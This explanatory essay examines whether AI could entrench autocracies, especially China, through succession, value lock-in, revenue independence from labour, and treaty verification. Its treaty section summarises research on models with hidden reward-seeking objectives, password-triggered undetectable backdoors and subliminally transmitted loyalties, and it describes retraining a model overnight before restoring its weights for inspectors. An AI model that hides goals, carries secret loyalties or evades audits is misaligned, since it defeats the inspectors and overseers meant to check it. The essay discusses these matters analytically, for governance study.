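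Mao's death helped end totalitarian rule in Caplan's sense, but the Communist Party stayed in power and the rules about who could govern survived. Geddes and colleagues found that more than half of leadership changes in autocracies left the regime in place. Caplan's argument therefore explains why a founder's beliefs fade much better than it explains why one-party states collapse.

North Korea is a counterexample even to that narrower claim. Its founder, Kim Il Sung, passed power to his son, who passed it to Kim Jong Un. Kim Jong Un reportedly went to school in Switzerland, but that did not lead him to dismantle the system. Hereditary rule gave the family an obvious successor but left the country very poor and isolated.

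Xi Jinping was born in 1953 and began his third term as party leader in 2022 without naming an heir. AI could affect what happens when he dies or leaves office, even if it never governs by itself. If he alone had held command rights over an automated police force, his death would leave it without a lawful commander or under the control of whoever had his passwords. A system with a rule for transferring those rights could make a handover safer by keeping that force from anyone who lost the party's leadership vote. The party would have to write the rule while Xi was alive, and it would limit his freedom to change his choice of heir.

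80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, mentions two drastic ways AI might solve a dictator's succession problem. AI might speed up medical research enough to extend his life, or he might order an AI system to carry on his policies after he died. A longer life would only delay succession, since he could still be murdered or lose his mental abilities, but an AI successor would eliminate the problem if it worked.

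### Preserving a founder's goals

In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that AI able to match people at most intellectual work would make value lock-in technically feasible. In their view, institutions built on such AI could, with high probability, pursue almost any chosen goal for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Their argument depends on several assumptions, and they do not claim that anyone will lock in values this way.

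The founder's values have to survive as information. A computer can copy a file exactly and repair damage, whereas a religion or a party relies on teachers passing its beliefs to students, who forget some and reinterpret others. Suppose each stored copy of a digit has a 1% chance of being corrupted in a year. If the computer keeps three copies and accepts the value that at least two share, the chance of an error is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. With five copies it is about 0.001%. After each check, the computer replaces the damaged copies and starts again. This is the most secure part of the argument, because ordinary data storage already works this way.

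Exact copying also preserves mistakes. A founder might write that the state must always protect "stability" without considering whether that means stable prices, stable borders or no change in who governs. He could store more than a text, such as an AI trained on thousands of his decisions, which would imitate his judgement in familiar cases but might be badly wrong about cases he never faced. Exact copying would preserve any such errors long after the people who knew him well enough to object had died.

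An AI must also keep pursuing those values while it learns. That would be fairly easy to arrange if its goals were stored separately from the rest of its thinking, where nothing else could edit them. Human values seem to be mixed up with habits and experience, and a person who moves to another country may slowly come to want different things. Current language models don't store their values separately either, so further training can change their behaviour in unexpected ways.

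A regime could try to manage this by regularly resetting its AI to an earlier version, or by asking an archived copy to approve important decisions. But a copy from 2040 would not understand the technology or politics of 2340. Someone would have to explain them, and could influence its verdict by choosing what to tell it. If the copy learned enough to judge for itself, its values might change in the process. Having many copies check each other would catch random faults, but would be less effective against a flaw they all shared from the start.

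The institution must then defeat everyone who wants to stop it. 80,000 Hours lists outside competition, internal resistance and succession as the forces that have ended such regimes. An AI that controlled the army and police might suppress resistance at home, but it couldn't be relied on to do the same to a foreign power with equally good AI. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make their strongest claim for an institution that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up and defend. A single country's ruling party would be in a much weaker position.

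A government run by AI would also face Caplan's dilemma if it had foreign rivals. If freer countries kept inventing better technology, the regime would have to learn from them or fall behind, and what it learned could weaken its adherence to the founder's doctrine. An AI would probably be better than an official at studying foreign engineering without adopting foreign politics. But its makers would still have to let it update its beliefs about the world without letting its aims change, which is the same unsolved technical problem.

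Foreign rivals might not help people who live under an autocracy with advanced AI. Amodei describes a world in which several autocratic powers have advanced AI and none can conquer the others, but each can repress its own citizens. Mutual deterrence could even protect such a government from the kind of foreign defeat that ended Nazi Germany.

Finally, permanent rule requires a ruler who wants permanence enough to give up control. Rulers change their minds, as the Chinese government did about zero-COVID. If Xi could order an AI guardian to accept a new doctrine, so could a successor with the same authority, and the doctrine would not be permanent. If Xi made it refuse all such orders, he would create a power in China that he could not overrule. He might prefer to keep control while he lived and have the system start refusing orders when he died. His colleagues would then have a strong reason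 to disable it before his death, because it would bind them and not him.

This objection makes deliberate lock-in less likely, but lock-in could still happen by accident. A government could give AI systems one task after another for ordinary reasons, such as cost and speed, until nobody knew how to replace them. The doctrine built into them might then persist simply because changing it had become too risky.

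### How long permanent rule would have to last

80,000 Hours uses the term "stable totalitarianism" for a totalitarian regime that keeps power for centuries or millennia. To last that long, a regime would need a failure rate far below any in the historical record.

| Yearly failure rate | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | Almost zero |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
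| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

To have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, a regime would need an annual failure rate of about 0.07%, roughly a fortieth of the 3% in the illustrative example and far below the 2% that Geddes and colleagues found for monarchies. Better surveillance and more reliable police might lower a one-party state's rate from 3% to 2% or 1%, but the regime would still almost certainly end within a few centuries. The possibility of permanent rule therefore depends almost entirely on the chance that some future system would nearly eliminate every major cause of collapse.

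Nobody can measure the chance of permanent rule, and the published figures are personal judgements. In a 2008 post on Econlib, Caplan gave a 5% probability that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He was especially worried about world government because it would have no free neighbours to tempt its future leaders. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism at below 1% over roughly the next century. It assumes, among other things, that a dictator who tried to entrench himself with suitable technology would have a 5% chance of succeeding, and it says it is very uncertain about all its numbers. The two estimates cover different periods and outcomes, so the gap between them doesn't show how far the forecasters disagree.

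### Whether a secure leadership would relax

Contributors to online forums about AI risk disagree about how China's leaders would behave if AI made them impossible to overthrow. Some expect the leaders to loosen control. They argue that a government jails critics mainly because criticism might spread and bring it down. If everyone knew that no protest could succeed, officials could let people complain and use drones to stop the few who turned to violence. The leaders might also use their new wealth to make themselves popular, at little cost to themselves.

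Others expect the party to freeze its doctrine. It has changed its outlook several times since 1949, but usually after a leader died or a policy failed badly. Leaders who no longer feared either would have less reason to reconsider anything. If the government could never be replaced, the freedom to criticise it would also be limited, because the government could withdraw that freedom at any time.

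The available evidence better supports the second group. The Carnegie Endowment found that Chinese leaders loosened their control of AI when they felt weak and tightened it when they felt strong. Xi has also tightened political control since 2012, even though the party faced no organised rival. Neither case closely matches complete security, since leaders can feel strong and still fear losing power. Leaders may also censor because they believe in their doctrine or dislike insults, and those motives would remain even if their power were completely secure.

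In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, Tomás B. (2025) asked readers of the forum LessWrong why they preferred American control of AGI to Chinese control. Erich Grunewald replied that Chinese censorship would make it harder for the world to learn about accidents and reckless decisions, and that American voters, courts and journalists could resist someone who used an early system to concentrate power. Another contributor thought China would share the wealth from AI more equally. Jackson Wagner considered Xi's record mixed, citing his campaigns against poverty and inequality but also the repression in Xinjiang, Tibet and Hong Kong.

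The contributor sanyer rejected the comparison, arguing that whichever group controlled superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, would gain a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country, and that American checks and balances would not survive it. Mateusz Bagiński, playing devil's advocate, replied that an AI might find a fairer way to combine people's preferences than current elections do. Sanyer thought it much more likely that the AI would serve its creators. These are opinions from a discussion thread, and none of the contributors could point to a government that had faced this situation.

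Forethought's analysis supports part of sanyer's case. It warns that AI-enabled coups could happen in established democracies, and in one of its scenarios a president hacks the army's machines and disbands the legislature. Amodei also ranks democracies with advanced AI second on his list of dangers, because tools that need few operators could bypass the safeguards that keep armies from being used at home.

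American institutions would matter most before anyone had full control. Congress could refuse to fund a system that obeyed only the president, a court could suspend it, and an engineer could tell a newspaper about it. In China the leader chairs the body that would approve such a system, and the party controls the courts and the press. An American president would have to act before his term ended, while Xi faces no legal term limit. These differences could shrink quickly in a war, when American officials might give a president emergency powers and buy military AI before anyone had tested whom it would obey.

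## What happens when a government depends less on its citizens' work

A ruler with machine enforcers would still need money, and governments get most of theirs, directly or indirectly, from people's work. This gives workers some power even in a one-party state. In August 1980, strikers in Gdańsk and other Polish cities forced the Communist government to accept an independent trade union, partly because the government couldn't afford idle shipyards and mines. It imposed martial law 16 months later, but after more strikes in 1988 it agreed to negotiate, and it lost power the following year. A government with another source of income would have had less reason to give way.

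### The same strike under two budgets

Suppose a government collects 100 units of revenue, of which 80 depend on labour. If a tenth of the workers strike and revenue falls in proportion, the government loses 8 units. If AI does most of the work and only 20 units depend on labour, the same strike costs the government 2 units. If meeting the strikers' demands would cost 5 units, the first government saves money by conceding, while the second saves money by refusing. This calculation leaves out the risk that a strike turns into an uprising, which could frighten either government into conceding.

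Revenue can depend on labour even when a state collects little tax on wages. Personal income tax brings in less than a tenth of China's tax revenue. Value-added tax brings in the most, and companies pay it on goods and services made by workers and bought mostly by them.

### What oil income did for autocrats

The closest precedent is oil. A ruler who controls oil income can keep taxes low and spend more on his supporters, so he has less need to bargain with anyone. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2013) reviews the research and finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable.

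*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) disputes the claim that resource wealth blocks democracy. Oil states may differ from other countries in ways unrelated to oil, such as their history or institutions, so Haber and Menaldo compared each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800. They found no systematic tendency for resource wealth to have this effect.

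Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. No country produced even $100 of oil per person before 1918, so a century of the data has little to do with oil. Between 1940 and 1980, countries above that level became democratic about as often as the rest. After 1980, countries below it became democratic more than twice as often as those above it, and five times as often when the threshold was $500. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to the 1970s, when governments nationalised their oil industries and took profits that had gone to foreign companies.

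They also criticise Haber and Menaldo's finding that most of 53 resource-reliant states eventually became more democratic. Countries without oil became more democratic by a much larger margin. This objection is convincing, because relying on resources can slow a country's move towards democracy without stopping it.

A dictatorship can also fall to another dictatorship, which studies of democratisation don't count. Wright, Frantz and Geddes (2015), in *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival*, counted both kinds of ending. After controlling for fixed differences between countries, they found that oil helped regimes survive mainly by protecting them from rival autocratic groups. Oil income also raised military spending, which may have deterred coups. Their result differs from Andersen and Ross's, and the disagreement over democratisation isn't settled. But the finding about rival groups suggests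 that a new source of income could reduce the threat from insiders as well as from workers.

Oil is no guarantee of survival. The Shah of Iran and Muammar Qaddafi both had large oil revenues when uprisings overthrew them.

### From oil to AI

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) extends the argument to AI that can do most jobs better and more cheaply than people. States now pay for schools, roads and courts partly because these make citizens more productive, which raises revenue. If AI produced most of the revenue, governments would lose much of their incentive to invest in people. Drago and Laine expect a stronger effect than with oil, because AI could also replace soldiers and civil servants, and it doesn't run out.

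Some oil states look after their citizens. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had slightly more than $8,000 of resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and the same autocrats had ruled them since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers of oil-rich states build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt.

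Drago and Laine doubt that this would help people under an autocracy with advanced AI, since the state could detect nearly every threat and use drones against an uprising. No state has such systems yet, so this is a forecast. Benefits would also become cheaper relative to the economy as it grew. A pension scheme that costs 10% of national output today would cost 1% if output rose tenfold and pensions stayed the same, so even a fairly indifferent ruler might pay for it to avoid trouble. But the pensioners would have little power to stop him from cancelling it.

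*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a broader process that requires no coup or plan. Economies and states serve people's interests partly because they need people to work, fight and administer. As AI takes over these roles one at a time, ordinary people lose influence, and a loss in one area makes losses elsewhere more likely. For example, companies that profit from automation can use the money to lobby for laws that favour it. A country that holds back from automating may fall behind its rivals.

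In their worst case, all of humanity loses control, including the people in charge. A party secretary who approves whatever his AI advisers draft might keep his title for decades while losing his influence over policy. The regime would look very durable by the usual definition, because the formal rules about who may rule would still be in force. Both works rest mainly on theory and historical comparisons, since no state has yet depended on income from AI.

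### Why AI income is less secure than oil

Oil can stay in the ground for decades and still be worth selling, but AI income depends on a constant supply of electricity, new chips every few years, skilled staff and customers who can pay. Anyone who can withhold one of these has some bargaining power with the government.

In the second budget above, suppose that the other 80 units come from AI and that a quarter of them depend on one group of data centres. If a few hundred technicians shut it down, the government loses 20 units, far more than the 8 it would lose in the mass strike under the first budget. Oil states have the same weakness on a smaller scale. In late 1978, a strike by Iran's oil workers stopped most of the country's oil exports and helped force the Shah from power. AI would therefore move bargaining power from millions of workers to a much smaller group, which the state could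 more easily watch and pay well. If AI could eventually maintain its own data centres, even that group would lose its bargaining power.

A government that depends less on its citizens' work may still need them as customers. An oil exporter can sell to foreigners while its own people stay poor, but a Chinese AI company that sells mainly at home needs households with incomes, or businesses that sell to those households. Drago and Laine reply that companies and states could increasingly trade with each other, in chips, energy, land and robots, until consumers hardly mattered. Selling AI abroad would delay the problem, but foreign governments could block those sales.

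AI profits would also have to reach the treasury. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil protected autocrats only after they had taken control of its revenue. In China, AI profits would go first to private companies, and people who run open-weight models get much of the benefit without paying the developer. The state could raise taxes or take over a company, but there isn't much to take yet. According to official figures in Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026), the core AI industry was worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $179 billion) in 2025. A tenth of that would be about 120 billion yuan, or roughly half a percent of the government's annual budget revenue of about 22 trillion.

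### Job losses as a source of unrest

AI could hurt workers long before it makes a government rich. Since Deng Xiaoping's reforms, the Chinese Communist Party has pointed to rising living standards as a reason it should govern. If AI raised output while many households became poorer, national growth figures would do little to support that claim.

In its employment plan for 2026–2030, the government describes employment as a matter of the country's lasting peace and stability, as well as people's livelihoods. Its minimum goal is to avoid large-scale unemployment.

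China's state-owned companies laid off about 28 million workers between 1998 and 2003. In 2002 tens of thousands protested in the north-eastern cities of Daqing and Liaoyang over severance pay, unpaid wages and corruption. The authorities made some payments and jailed protest leaders, and the regime survived. But exports and private companies were growing quickly at the time and gave many people new work. AI might leave fewer such jobs, and laid-off programmers may be better at organising online than steelworkers were in 2002.

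Several Chinese economists expect AI to bring losses before gains. In *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*, Cai responds to growing public concern by recommending better welfare and reform of household registration, which ties many benefits to a person's official home. In a 2025 article, Cai warns that new jobs may be fewer than those AI destroys and may arrive later. He has separately proposed using productivity gains from AI to pay for more universal social security.

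Yang Liu, Peng Haigen and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about timing in *人工智能、劳动力市场摩擦与货币政策“稳就业”调控效应*, using a mathematical model of the economy. In their model, AI replaces workers at once, but the extra income that would create demand for new workers comes later. Cutting interest rates helps less than usual because companies use the cheap loans to expand with machines instead of hiring. Bai, Zhu and Luo (2026), in *人工智能的自学习能力、就业冲击与法定工作时间*, add AI's ability to learn by itself to a standard model of automation. They get bleaker results than the standard model gives, and suggest gradually shortening the legal working week. Both papers are theoretical, and neither measures unrest.

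### Chinese jobs in late 2026

China's official figures show no sudden rise in overall unemployment, but the rate is much higher among young people. *兩連降！大陸10月青年失業率降至17.2%* (聯合新聞網, 2026), from a Taiwanese news site, gives the October rates, including 17.2% for young people.

| Age group in cities | Unemployment, October 2026 |
|---|---|
| 16–24, excluding students | 17.2% |
| 25–29, excluding students | 7.3% |
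| 30–59 | 3.9% |
| All | 5.1% |

China's urban unemployment rate averaged 5.2% over the first ten months of the year, the same as a year earlier and below the government's target of about 5.5%, according to Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026). Cheng (2026), in *China's Youth Unemployment Hits Record High*, reported that youth unemployment reached a record in September, as new graduates entered the labour market. The record covers only a short period because the statistics bureau has published the current series, which excludes students, only since January 2024.

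These figures don't show how much AI has contributed. China has a very large number of graduates and a slowing economy, either of which could explain high youth unemployment. The urban survey may also miss migrant workers who return to their villages after losing their jobs. Even AI adoption is hard to measure. Xinhua's October guidelines report says that more than 30% of larger manufacturers had adopted AI by the end of 2025, while Xinhua's *China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances* (2026) puts adoption across "key industries" above 80%. The two figures presumably use different definitions.

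At a press conference on 10 October, Li Zhong, a vice minister of human resources, promised to address AI's effect on employment and promote responsible development. On 23 October, the State Council, China's cabinet, published guidelines with 18 tasks. The guidelines' stated purpose is to use AI to create jobs and improve job quality while limiting how many workers it displaces.

*What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?* (Rai, 2026) describes the plan's main measures. Under the plan, some AI projects that could significantly affect jobs would need an employment-risk assessment. Labour-intensive industries should introduce AI cautiously, and dangerous or hard-to-fill jobs should get it first. The guidelines encourage companies to create an "unemployment buffer period", in which they warn workers in advance and help them retrain or move to another job. Eligible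 workers who still lose their jobs would get unemployment insurance, but the plan includes no separate compensation payment for people replaced by AI.

聯合新聞網's *AI搶飯碗！陸開發AI新職缺 管控失業* adds that the guidelines bring AI job losses under the government's existing system for preventing large-scale unemployment and tell officials to work together on labour disputes involving AI. A government might do this to help workers, to prevent protests, or both.

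Workers may have some legal protection too. In May 2026 a Chinese court ruled that a company had unlawfully dismissed an employee because of AI, according to iXBT (2026), a Russian technology site that cites Reuters. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling.

### Which effect is likely to come first

Workers will probably have grievances over jobs before their government can do without their taxes. A company can replace its call-centre staff as soon as AI does that job cheaply enough. But the state would become independent of labour only if AI replaced most of the workforce and generated large profits, and the state collected much of those profits as tax.

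The length of the gap is much less certain. Zhang Dandan, a Peking University economist quoted in an Elbalad News summary of a China Daily article (2026), says businesses take time to adopt new capabilities, which gives officials time to prepare. China's working-age population is also shrinking, so AI may fill some jobs that would otherwise stay empty. The government could borrow to pay benefits before AI income arrives. But if AI could do most office work within a few years, it might displace people faster than any retraining could help them.

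If job losses come before AI income, a regime could be more likely to fall early on even if its long-run odds of survival don't change. Suppose job losses raise the illustrative regime's yearly failure rate from 3% to 4% for ten years, and AI income then lowers it to 2% for another ten. The regime's chance of lasting all 20 years is 0.96^10 × 0.98^10, or 54%, the same as without AI. But its chance of falling in the first decade rises from 26% to 34%. Nobody knows whether job losses would add a full percentage point to the yearly risk, or whether AI income would later remove one.

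The Chinese government can reduce the early danger by slowing automation, as its guidelines recommend for labour-intensive industries. That would also keep it dependent on its workers for longer. But its drive to spread AI agents across major industries encourages faster automation, so local officials will have to decide which policy to follow when a large employer wants to replace half its staff.

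## Whether treaties could constrain the values of a state's AI

A government that depended less on its citizens would still have to deal with other governments, some of which might want a treaty on how it trains its AI. Treaties could limit several things, and each would need a different kind of inspection.

| What the treaty limits | Example of a rule | What inspectors would examine |
|---|---|---|
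| Computing power | No training run above a set number of operations | Chips, electricity use and data centres |
| Capabilities | No system that can design a biological weapon | The finished model's test results |
| Uses | No weapon fires without a person's approval | Equipment, orders and procedures |
| Values | No system trained to keep a party in power | Training records, the model's behaviour and its makers' intentions |

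### One clause, step by step

To enforce the clause in the last row, "no system shall be trained to keep a party in power", China, the United States and other countries would have to agree on what it means, inspect the training, test the finished model, prove that the tested weights are the ones in use, detect later changes and respond to a breach.

Defining a ban on AI trained to serve a political party would be a serious problem. Since 2018 the first article of China's constitution has described the Communist Party's leadership as the defining feature of Chinese socialism, so a model trained only to obey Chinese law would also be trained to support the party's rule. The ban, if read literally, would also cover a tool that a party in a democracy had trained to win votes. Negotiators could narrow it to systems that obstruct a lawful transfer of power from one party to another. But a one-party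 state has no lawful way to transfer power to another party, so Beijing could sign without changing anything.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention also bans activities according to their purpose. A country may keep dangerous germs to develop vaccines but not to make weapons, and the convention does not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for years afterwards.

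An inspector who read a model's pretraining text would learn little about its developer's intentions, because ordinary collections of Chinese web text contain a good deal of state media, and American companies train on such text too. Post-training records are better evidence, such as the principles a company wrote for its model or the answers its annotators preferred. But the company could show inspectors one set of records and train on another.

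Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to verify a developer's account of how it trained a model. Chips would regularly record a digital fingerprint of the weights they were training, and the developer would give inspectors a full record of the run. Inspectors could then repeat randomly chosen parts of the run and check that the results matched the fingerprints. No treaty has used this method on a frontier model. It requires chips that their owners can't tamper with, and the developer would have to show inspectors its most valuable secrets.

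Even complete and honest training records may not reveal a model's values. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), a model that preferred owls wrote lists of numbers. A second model, built from the same starting weights, came to prefer owls after training on those lists, which never mentioned animals. If political loyalty can pass between models in the same way, an inspector could read every line of the training data and find no sign of it.

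The next step is to test the finished model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, pleasing the software that scored its answers, and asked four teams to find it. Three teams had access to the weights and training data, and all succeeded. The fourth, which could only question the model, failed. If a treaty let inspectors question a model but not examine its weights or training data, they would probably miss a lot.

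A secret loyalty could also stay inactive until the model received a password. If the password was six words from a list of 10,000, there would be 10^24 possibilities, and a tester trying a million a second would need about 30 billion years to try them all. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can hide a backdoor that no practical amount of questioning will reveal.

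Tests are much better at finding an open political slant. Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights and compare its answers about China with another model's, and researchers have done this without a treaty. But police and military models aren't available to download.

If a model passed, its fingerprint would identify the tested weights, but inspectors would still need to know whether a police data centre or a drone was running those weights. Some chips can use a secret key stored inside them to sign a statement of what software they have loaded. Such a statement is less convincing when the inspected state owns the chip and may have designed it. In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers extracted such keys from Intel and AMD processors. Matching weights would also prove little if officials had since changed the model's hidden instructions or connected it to a database of party documents.

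Later changes to the weights could be very quick. Waight and colleagues made a model more favourable to the Chinese government by retraining it on only 6,400 articles. Training takes roughly six arithmetical operations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word). If the articles averaged 1,000 tokens, retraining that 13-billion-parameter model took about:

6 × 13 billion × 6.4 million ≈ 5 × 10^17 operations

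A server with eight modern chips could do this in about three minutes, assuming each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second. The same work on a model a hundred times larger would take four to five hours. Any data centre that can run a large model for the public could therefore retrain it overnight, then restore the original weights before an inspector arrived.

Even with proof of a breach, other countries might do little. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of breaking the treaty on intermediate-range missiles but did not withdraw until 2019, even though the missiles threatened its allies. An AI that helps the Chinese Communist Party stay in power mainly harms people in China, who would have no say in enforcing the treaty. To work, sanctions would have to hurt the party's leaders more than losing power would, and it is hard to think of any that could.

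### MIRI's limit on computing power

The most detailed public design for an AI treaty avoids most of these problems because it doesn't try to regulate values. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation mainly concerned that AI much smarter than people could escape human control and cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building such AI until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades. Both countries would have to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

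| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 | Banned |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |

The upper limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computing, and the largest known Chinese training run about 20 times. People could keep using existing models.

The coalition would enforce the limits by tracking AI chips, which are expensive and come from few suppliers. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, whistleblower tips and inspections that a suspicious country could demand. The coalition would track new chips from the factory onward. Monitors would then check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

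The draft also bans research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, partly because better methods let developers get more capability from the same amount of computing. Inspectors would interview researchers to enforce this ban. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Its members could punish violators with sanctions and visa bans and, if necessary, disrupt a dangerous project.

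The low limit makes the coalition's job harder. With the same assumption about chip speed, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 29,000 chips running for 100 days, but a run of 10^24 would take only about 290 chips for the same time. A building with 290 chips would be much easier to hide, so the coalition would have to find nearly all of the world's advanced chips, including any that smugglers had brought into China.

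The draft limits capability, and none of its thresholds depends on a model's values. If the coalition approved, a Chinese company could use 10^23 operations to train a model on Xi Jinping Thought. Retraining an existing model on 6,400 articles takes roughly a 20,000th of the computation that requires monitoring. Facial recognition and chatbot censorship could also continue, since both work with existing systems.

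A limit on capability could still affect regime durability, because the forecasts of machine armies, AI-enabled coups and permanent rule all depend on systems far more capable than today's. If MIRI's draft stopped anyone from building those systems, it would do more to prevent permanent rule than a clause on values that nobody could check. But existing models would keep improving somewhat if the research ban failed.

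Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan also creates some risk of authoritarian control, though they think the risk would be greater without an agreement. The plan would give the Chinese Communist Party half the votes, at least initially, on a council that decides who may build advanced AI, and would require governments everywhere to watch their AI researchers closely. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

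### Enforcing a treaty inside China

*A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful AI. It relies on national regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making". These regulators would license AI companies and could shut down training runs, prosecute individuals and break up companies. In a red-team exercise, a critic looked for ways the plan could fail under China's political system.

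China has no regulator that is independent of the party. In the early 2000s the government tried to create one for electricity and failed. Regulators can act forcefully when the leaders want them to, as when they stopped Ant Group's share sale in 2020, but they would be unlikely to shut down a training run that Xi Jinping wanted to continue.

Local governments would do much of the daily enforcement, and they have reasons to protect successful companies. After Beijing began a campaign against air pollution in 2013, officials in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment. Compliance improved when the central government sent its own inspectors, who bypassed the local authorities. An AI company such as iFlytek, which is important to Anhui province, might receive similar protection from local officials.

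Companies could also evade the rules without help from officials. A laboratory might train several models just below the legal limit, using smuggled chips for some of them, and then combine them into a more capable system. It is unclear how well this would work compared with one large training run. More efficient training methods would also let a company build a stronger model without crossing the limit. Chinese technology companies face fierce competition and often have weak internal oversight, so a company's review board might not object.

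The greatest danger is that China's leaders would decide to break the treaty themselves. Suppose a government would gain 10 units by cheating and lose 30 if it were caught. If inspectors had a 20% chance of catching it, its expected loss would be 6 and it would still gain by cheating, but a 50% chance would raise the expected loss to 15 and make cheating not worthwhile. China has more to lose from getting caught while it depends on foreign chips, because other countries could cut off the supply. This deterrent will weaken as Huawei and other Chinese suppliers improve. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Democracies leave treaties too. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted missile defences.

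China's civil nuclear industry is the best evidence that a one-party state can accept foreign inspectors and regulate a dangerous technology competently. Its safety regulator belongs to a government ministry and isn't independent of the party, yet the industry has a good record by most accounts. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects some Chinese civil facilities in cooperation with Chinese authorities. A treaty on AI could offer training and equipment to local officials, which would also give outsiders a better view of what those officials were doing. Party committees inside companies could help enforce it.

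But China chooses which facilities to offer the IAEA, and the inspections don't cover its nuclear weapons. The Communist Party also has no interest in letting a reactor melt down. A limit on AI that might escape human control is similar to reactor safety, because an accident would hurt the party too. A ban on training AI to keep the party in power is much less like reactor safety.

### What human-rights treaties changed

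Human-rights treaties provide the closest evidence on whether a treaty could constrain the values of a state's AI, because governments that sign them make promises about how they treat their own citizens. In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), Oona Hathaway compared the records of 166 countries over almost 40 years on matters such as torture, fair trials and genocide. She found that countries that had ratified the treaties did not generally behave better than similar ones that hadn't, and sometimes behaved worse. She argued that governments get credit for signing, while weak monitoring means they face few consequences for breaking their promises.

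Christopher Fariss later challenged this finding. He argued that human-rights monitors had become stricter over time, which made recent abuses look worse by comparison. After he corrected for this, ratification was associated with better behaviour. But governments that already intended to improve may have been more likely to ratify, which could explain the association.

Beth Simmons found in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) that human rights treaties helped most in countries that were partly democratic or in political transition, where citizens had reasons to use them and some ability to do so through courts and protests. She found little benefit in stable autocracies, where citizens had few ways to hold the government to its promise. China and Vietnam are both stable autocracies.

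Dictatorships may gain from signing treaties. The 1984 UN Convention against Torture allows countries to prosecute torturers from other countries. In *Political Institutions and Human Rights*, James Vreeland (2008) found that dictatorships with several parties were more likely than other dictatorships both to practise torture and to join the convention. He argues that rulers who share some power face more open opposition, which they repress, but also more pressure to make concessions, such as signing treaties.

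*Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?* (Hollyer and Rosendorff, 2011) argues that dictators sign to show their opponents that they will fight hard to keep power. The signal is credible because a dictator who signs and goes on torturing faces a greater risk of prosecution if he falls. Some opponents then give up. As the theory predicts, authoritarian leaders who signed stayed in office longer and faced less opposition than those who didn't. This doesn't prove that signing kept them in power, because secure leaders may have been more willing to sign. The result also concerns individual leaders, not regimes.

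China doesn't fit Vreeland's pattern because it is a one-party state, yet it ratified the torture convention in 1988. But it rejected a procedure that lets a UN committee investigate evidence of systematic torture. If China accepted a treaty clause on AI values, it might similarly refuse inspections.

The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 is the strongest evidence that unenforced promises can matter in a one-party state. Soviet leaders wanted the agreement because it recognised Europe's post-war borders, and they accepted its human-rights commitments in return. Dissidents in Moscow and Prague then formed groups to document violations. The authorities jailed many members, but the groups gave activists across the Soviet bloc a shared standard and attracted foreign support. A treaty clause on AI could give Chinese engineers a similar standard to cite, though at great risk, and modern surveillance would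 make it harder for them to organise.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Values haven't been on the public agenda of the AI talks between the United States and China. Sheehan notes that the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue after Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials held the first round in September, during trade negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the AI dialogue.

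Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold another exchange by November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Beijing calls them the China-US AI Dialogue. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, notes that the White House announcement didn't specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would disclose.

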